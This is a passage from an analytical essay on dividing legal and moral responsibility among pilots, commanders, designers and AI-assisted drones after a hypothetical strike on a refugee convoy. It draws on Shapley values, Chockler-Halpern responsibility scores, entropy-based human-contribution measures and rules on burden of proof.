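The comparison shows how a machine could hold money, but not why it should. A fund can work without treating anything as a legal person. In Britain, when an insured self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, without the car being a party. Some military machines would also make odd defendants, because an attack drone that explodes on its target is destroyed when it causes the harm.

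Giving machines legal personality could also protect the people behind them. Suppose the families of forty refugees are each entitled to $250,000, or $10 million in total, but the drones' fund contains $2 million. If the drones are the only defendants, each family receives $50,000 and the company pays nothing more. A machine's fund should therefore only be an additional source of compensation, and the company and the state should remain liable for the shortfall.

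The danger to blameworthiness is greater. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) describes a warning by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that treating machines as agents could shift blame from their designers to the supposed autonomy of an algorithm. An air force could announce that a court had found the drones responsible, and the public might stop asking who chose the ten-second limit.

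As far as anyone knows, a court also could not punish a machine in any way that matters to it. A fine would take money that other people had put into the machine's fund, and Spadaro argued that reprogramming or deactivating the drones would hardly count as punishment. A company is different because fines cost its owners money, and its managers can understand a conviction and change how they work.

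### Could a future machine deserve blame?

Legal personality and moral agency are separate, since a statute can make something a legal person without making it capable of understanding what it did wrong. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, a study of international relations, defines moral agents as those able to deliberate, to understand and reflect on their actions and the likely results, to evaluate their reasons, and to act on that reflection. Erskine argues that some organisations, like most people, have these abilities. This supports the idea that non-humans can be blamed, and explains why a company might qualify when a drone does not.

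According to Erskine, present machines lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires, which is the ability to examine one's own reasons and act on the conclusions. AI systems have become much more capable since 2024, but completing harder tasks does not meet this test. A drone might identify vehicles better than any pilot without understanding why killing refugees is wrong.

Erskine leaves open the possibility that a future machine could qualify. Philosophers disagree about what it would need. On Czyszczoń's account, Daniel Dennett thinks the right mental processes could be enough, while David Chalmers thinks moral responsibility requires conscious experience. Courts would struggle to apply either test, and Chalmers's would be especially difficult because a machine could describe remorse without feeling any. A manufacturer or an air force would also have an interest in persuading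 the court that its machine had passed.

If a machine did pass, a court could reasonably ask it to explain its decision, condemn what it had done and limit its freedom to act. Its guilt would not excuse a commander who had ordered the attack, just as one soldier's guilt does not excuse another. Human soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but blaming a drone for obeying one would make sense only if it had been free to refuse, so the armed forces would have to give it that freedom before any attack.

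## How should a rule divide responsibility when human and machine influenced each other?

Several people may be at fault for the attack on the refugee convoy. The pilot approved it, the commander allowed ten seconds for the decision, an officer chose a low threshold for reporting military vehicles, and a designer replaced the drones' pictures with an icon. Each can say that the others influenced their actions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls for rules on how to divide responsibility between the operators and designers of military decision-support systems, including what each must do to prevent, detect and remedy harm. Anyone who writes such a rule must first decide whether one person's responsibility reduces another's.

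### Shares, full responsibility and joint responsibility

If responsibility comes in shares that add up to 100 per cent, a larger share for the commander means a smaller one for the pilot. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* used sliders that worked this way even for punishment, so participants could assign more to the employee only by assigning less to the employee's partner.

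A rule that divides responsibility into shares has to assign the machine's share to the people who built, configured and deployed it. If a court instead assigned 40 per cent of the responsibility to a team's drones, nobody would pay that part of the damages or serve that part of the sentence.

The alternative is to hold each contributor fully responsible, as Bellaby argues. But this does not distinguish a commander who knew about the refugees from an engineer who skipped one test, so a court would still have to judge how serious each person's fault was.

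In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) describes a third possibility. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb. Members of a drone crew analyse video of him, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller treats the killing as a joint action in which each person is responsible for their own part and all are jointly responsible for the death. He holds that machines, like volcanoes, can cause things but cannot be morally responsible, so they never bear any of the responsibility.

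Miller's account suits people who knowingly work together on an attack. It fits less well for a tester who finished work on the drones years earlier and never heard of the mission, although Miller would include designers and manufacturers who knew that a weapon was unpredictable. Members of a group may also each blame the group, which Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call a "circle of blame". Miller reduces this danger by keeping individual responsibility alongside joint responsibility.

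### Punishment and compensation need different rules

Dividing responsibility into shares is a bad basis for punishment. If ten people planned a murder and a court divided a twenty-year sentence equally among them, each would serve two years, and murderers could shorten their sentences by recruiting accomplices. Criminal courts are right to judge each person separately, because two people can be fully responsible for the same deaths and still deserve different sentences.

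Joint responsibility should not be enough to convict anyone. An analyst who checked the video carefully does not become guilty because the commander ignored the result. Miller suggests there may be grounds for holding whole units or institutions criminally liable as well as individuals. A fine on the air force, for example, could reflect a failure that many people contributed to.

Compensation is different because the families have suffered one loss, and somebody should pay for it in full, once. Suppose the drone company and the air force together owe them $10 million, and the company goes bankrupt. If the law divided the debt into shares, the families would lose the company's share. Under joint and several liability, the air force would have to pay that share too.

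Shares of responsibility become useful when the defendants divide liability among themselves. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds to the outcome. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Braking would have failed 20 per cent of the time for the first car and 60 per cent of the time for the second. The first car scores 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to prevent the crash. The scores add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained even if both had braked.

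The same method can divide the compensation for the attack on the convoy. Suppose that careful design would have halved the drones' error rate, from one civilian convoy in fifty to one in a hundred. Suppose also that a reasonable time limit would have let pilots catch half the errors instead of one in ten. The table gives the number of wrongful attacks for every 1,000 civilian convoys.

| | Reasonable time limit | Ten-second limit |
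|---|---|---|
| Careful design | 5 | 9 |
| Careless design | 10 | 18 |

The company's carelessness adds 5 attacks if the air force is careful and 9 if it is not, an average of 7. The air force's carelessness adds 4 attacks if the company is careful and 8 if it is not, an average of 6. The company should therefore bear 7/13 of the $10 million, or about $5.4 million, and the air force about $4.6 million. A court could do this calculation only if somebody had tested the whole team under different conditions.

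Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, note that Shapley values can put most blame on whoever contributed most to a task, which may not match what people think is fair. Both points are reasons to use such shares to divide compensation rather than to decide criminal guilt.

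### Was the act decisive?

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an act came to being decisive. If the act was a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that was not a cause scores 0.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6.

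Suppose a strike needs approval from both the machine and the human. Either could have prevented it by refusing, so each gets a responsibility score of 1. If approval from either is enough and both approve, one would have to refuse before the other's refusal could prevent the strike, so each scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same scores for two people who throw rocks at a bottle, depending on whether breaking it takes both rocks or just one.

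The scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. In the convoy case, the attack needed the drones' report and the pilot's approval, and perhaps also the low threshold and the short time limit. If removing any one of these would have saved the refugees, all four score 1. The scores then show that each factor mattered but provide no way to rank them. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

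An armed force could also easily exploit a rule based on these scores by adding officers whose approval is unnecessary, which would lower everyone's score. If any one of three officers can authorise a strike and all three do, each scores 1/3, but if all three must agree, each scores 1. Giving each officer a veto makes it harder for any of them to say that their approval did not matter, though each may still rely on the others to check.

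Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which depends on what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose that in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

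If the drones report 104 convoys as military during a campaign and four of them are civilian, a pilot who knows only this has a degree of blame of 4/104, or about 0.04, for killing civilians. Suppose the pilot didn't watch the video, which would have shown luggage and children and made the pilot 90 per cent sure that the vehicles were civilian. If we judge the pilot by what they would have known after watching it, their degree of blame is 0.9.

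Chockler and Halpern make the same point with the example of a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. The doctor did not know of the danger, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known. A court can't use the formula to decide which state of knowledge to apply. That depends on whether the doctor had a duty to check or, in the pilot's case, whether the pilot had the video and enough time to watch it.

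### How much did the human add?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask a different question: how much of the outcome comes from the human alone? Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty in something, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has none. For an operator who receives a machine's classification and decides whether to attack, the human contribution is

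H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Here Z is the outcome, attack or no attack, and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human scores 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about the outcome.

Suppose that half of the machine's recommendations are to attack and half are to hold fire, and that the human departs from each kind 5 per cent of the time. Attacks then happen half of the time, so H(Z) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is

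−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29,

so the human scores about 0.29. If the human departs from the recommendations only 1 per cent of the time, the score falls to about 0.08.

In Douer and Meyer's simulated weapon system, the human's responsibility score falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. The score is the same whether the human must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the model ignores time. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model with the behaviour of people using classification systems. They concluded that a person working with a far more capable system contributes little, even in a formally important role.

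The measure shows when human control is mainly nominal, but not whether the human acted well. An officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. One who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because the recommendation would still predict every decision.

### Why a low score is not an excuse

A score of 0.08 measures the human's average causal influence over many decisions, not an 8 per cent share of the blame for any one of them.

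A pilot can become more blameworthy even as their score falls. For example, a pilot might study the video one year and reject or change 5 per cent of the drones' recommendations, then get bored the next year, stop looking, and change 1 per cent. The pilot's score would fall from 0.29 to 0.08. If a low score were a defence, the law would reward people for approving recommendations without checking them.

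A night watchman who sleeps through a burglary is blamed for doing nothing to stop it. Likewise, when somebody has a duty to check and a real opportunity to do so, their lack of influence may itself be the fault.

A low score may still help the defence if every trained crew scores about 0.08 with the same display and time limit. The score is then evidence against whoever designed the approval step and told the public that this step kept people in control.

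Two-way influence is a further difficulty because the formula counts everything in Y as the machine's contribution. If the pilot's suspicion caused the drones to search again and report military vehicles, the formula would attribute that report entirely to the drones, although the pilot helped to produce it. The method also assumes that people and machines behave in a stable way, which is false if either is learning from the other.

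### Breaking the exchange into steps

Chockler and Halpern's method has a similar limit, because it works only on models without loops. An investigator can't simply enter that the pilot and the drones influenced each other, but has to enter each act separately, with its own time. Modeling the back-and-forth work that Hughes and Habli call reciprocal takes a long list of such acts, so a rule for such teams should require a timed record of the exchange. Suppose the record of the convoy attack contains four entries.

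| Time | Event | What a court should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The drones report eleven unidentified vehicles | Could the pilot see pictures as well as the label? |
| 14:00:20 | The pilot suspects that they are carrying troops and sends the drones back | What caused the suspicion? |
| 14:01:30 | The drones report military vehicles | Did the pilot's command make this label more likely? |
| 14:01:39 | The pilot approves the attack | What could the pilot have checked in nine seconds? |

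Engineers could rerun the software without the command at 14:00:20. If the label changes to "unidentified", the second report partly reflected the pilot's suspicion. A pilot who knew that the drones worked this way should not have treated the report as independent confirmation. If nobody had explained this to the pilot, the fault lies more with the designers and trainers.

### A test for following the machine

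A rule can start from the existing law of war, which, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, requires feasible precautions before each attack. A machine's recommendation can be part of those precautions, but an officer who relies on it should have some reason to think it reliable in that setting.

A court should ask what the person knew about the machine's errors, whether anything visible contradicted its output, and whether a check was possible in the time available. It should compare the person with others who had the same training and saw the same display. It should expect more checking when an attack could kill more people.

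According to the record above, the pilot had nine seconds to decide and was shown an icon. If the video was not available, following the drones may have been a reasonable mistake, unless the pilot had reason to distrust them. If a glance at the video on a second screen would have revealed the luggage, the pilot was probably negligent. If the pilot saw the luggage and approved the attack anyway, that starts to look like recklessness or worse.

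The pilot could also have held fire. Pilots who can't check the display should have to hold fire unless waiting would put people in immediate danger, as should the coalition commander with ninety seconds to decide. A pilot who knew of this rule and broke it would be at fault even if the display was misleading.

### A test for overriding the machine

Miller argues that operators can be responsible for overriding a machine against procedure as well as for failing to override it when they should. The destroyer captain's case needs the test for overriding, because the ship's system assessed the aircraft as benign and the captain fired anyway. On Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, the captain scores 1 and the system's assessment scores 0, because the assessment did not help cause the attack.

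That doesn't settle whether the captain acted unreasonably. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer accept that their entropy measure cannot be applied to a single event, and they offer two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. The other compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available action.

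In their example, a warning system reports a danger. On the system's evidence alone, the probability of danger is 72 per cent. The human has seen strong signs that there is no danger, and on those signs alone the probability would be 1 per cent. Combining the two gives 8 per cent. The human ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. The human's influence was large, since about 79 per cent of the information came from the human, but the decision was reasonable given the evidence. A court that looked only at the outcome would still blame the human.

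The same reasoning applies to the captain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aircraft assessed as benign has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. The captain then notices that its flight path is five times as common among attacking aircraft as among harmless ones. The odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 5:99, so the chance is still only about 5 per cent.

Whether to fire then depends on what is at stake. If a mistaken shot would kill two aviators and an unanswered attack would kill 40 sailors or more, firing would minimise the expected number of deaths, even with only a 5 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. Most people would find it alarming if captains shot down aircraft on so slight a suspicion. Douer and Meyer's measure takes as given how bad each mistake would be, so it would excuse a captain who valued the ship highly enough. The armed forces should set the threshold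 for firing in advance, within the law, rather than leave it to each captain's own estimate of what lives are worth.

The rule should also be stricter about overriding a machine to open fire than to hold fire, because holding fire usually leaves time for another look, while opening fire may do irreversible harm. An officer who overrides the machine to open fire should need specific evidence that it lacked or had misread. If the captain had no such evidence and skipped an available check, such as calling the aircraft by radio or contacting the neighbouring battlegroup, the override was unreasonable. If the system had missed two real attacks that month, the captain would have a better defence, and whoever left it in service would have more to explain.

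### Earlier settings and feedback

People should also be responsible for choices they made before the exchange began. The officer who chose the threshold for reporting military vehicles should be judged on that choice by what they knew at the time. If the officer chose it for open desert and someone else sent the drones over a refugee road, most of the fault lies with the person who sent them there.

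Feedback is harder to judge because many people may each contribute a little. Suppose the software starts treating a type of lorry as military once six of a squadron's eleven pilots approve that label, and all eleven approve it. Each pilot's responsibility score is 1/6, as in the 11–0 election. The engineer who let unchecked approvals retrain the software scores 1, because the approvals would have changed nothing without that choice.

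The scores are a reasonable guide here, but what the pilots knew matters more. Pilots who did not know that their approvals were training the drones are hardly to blame for what the drones learned. If the air force told them, approving attacks carelessly is itself a fault, even when the attack was lawful.

### Tracing back to the interface

People tend to blame whoever carried out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack banks, or the roles were reversed. Participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever one did the hacking. That tendency is reasonable when the one who acts also chooses the method. In the convoy case it would lead investigators to blame the pilot, so the rule should require them to ask who shaped what the pilot saw.

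Qi and colleagues offer one way to divide responsibility when software decides alone if it is confident and refers doubtful cases to a human. If the software doesn't refer a case and makes a mistake that a human would have avoided, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the referral mechanism. A legal rule should hold only the designer responsible, for the reasons that apply to any machine's share. In the convoy case, the designer is whoever decided that the display would show "military" instead of "uncertain, check the video".

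Qi and colleagues would also hold the human responsible whenever the software asks for help and the human gets it wrong, even if anyone would have made the same mistake. That rule is too harsh for punishment, because a pilot who is warned with two seconds left has a duty to act but no means of doing so.

Jiang and Naumov give a more general argument for tracing back. They imagine two factories beside a river, each with enough pollutant to kill the fish. The first decides whether to dump its pollutant, and the second decides after seeing what the first did. If the first dumps, neither had a sure way of saving the fish, because the second was too late and the first could not have stopped the second from dumping. But by holding back, the first could have ensured that the second would be answerable for any deaths. The first is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is accountable, which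 Jiang and Naumov call *second-order responsibility*. They prove that if each party acts once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level.

Taken literally, their definition fits the pilot badly, because the pilot could always have saved the refugees by holding fire. It also assumes that people know what those before them did, and the pilot did not know what the display left out. But the idea is still valuable for dividing responsibility between pilot and commander. If the commander gives the pilot the video and enough time, the pilot is answerable for a careless decision. If the commander provides only an icon and ten seconds, the commander should answer for leaving nobody able to decide properly.

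Interfaces can also remove options. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from. The AI was always right, so the restriction made people safer, but it may also have undermined the genuine responsibility that was the reason for having a human there. If an interface leaves only one option, whoever decided to remove the others should answer for the choice.

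An inquiry that traces responsibility back to earlier decisions should stop when it reaches people who took reasonable care given what they could foresee. Without a limit, it would reach people with only a remote connection to the harm. Finding an earlier person responsible should not automatically clear those already found responsible. For example, a misleading display may excuse a pilot who could not have recognized the error, but not one who knew the display was wrong.

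### Who should have to prove what?

In civil cases, a claimant normally has to prove the essential parts of the claim, and the defendant has to prove any separate defence. Walker-Munro and Assaad cite the Australian case *Currie v Dempsey* for this rule. The rule is hard on the refugees' families, because the air force and the company hold nearly all the evidence. If the air force failed to keep or produce the record, a court could fairly presume that the display was misleading and let the air force prove otherwise. If that presumption were wrong, a defence ministry would lose money, but it could have avoided the error by keeping the record.

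A criminal court should be much more reluctant to presume fault. The Rome Statute requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused, so the International Criminal Court could not presume that a pilot who followed a wrong recommendation had failed to check it. National law is more flexible. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a case about a man who collected cannabis at a Paris airport, the European Court of Human Rights allowed criminal presumptions within reasonable limits.

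Under an *evidential* burden, the pilot would only have to point to some evidence for the excuse, such as the nine seconds in the record, and the prosecutor would then have to disprove it. Under a *legal* burden, the pilot would have to prove the excuse on the balance of probabilities, so if the evidence were evenly balanced, the court would have to convict someone who was as likely to be innocent as guilty.

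Placing an evidential burden on the pilot is fair if the pilot can see the record, but a legal burden would be unfair because the pilot's accuser would usually control the evidence needed to discharge it. A presumption of carelessness would also often be false. If ordinary crews catch only one error in ten within the time limit, the law would presume that the nine in ten ordinary pilots who miss the error were careless.

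The case for placing a legal burden on organisations is stronger. In Britain, an employer charged under the general duties of work safety law must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal accepted this in 2002, partly because the employer knows what precautions it took and partly because the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. Under Australia's current work safety law, the prosecutor must prove that the employer could reasonably have done more. The British approach seems fair for a drone company that faces a fine, because the company chose its tests and can produce the results. It would be unfair to an individual tester who faces prison and no longer has access to the files.

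In a criminal trial, a gap in the record will usually help the pilot by creating reasonable doubt. The pilot should get the benefit of that doubt, but this gives an air force that wants to protect its own people a reason to destroy the record. Deliberately destroying it should therefore be a separate offence, which prosecutors could prove without knowing what the record contained.
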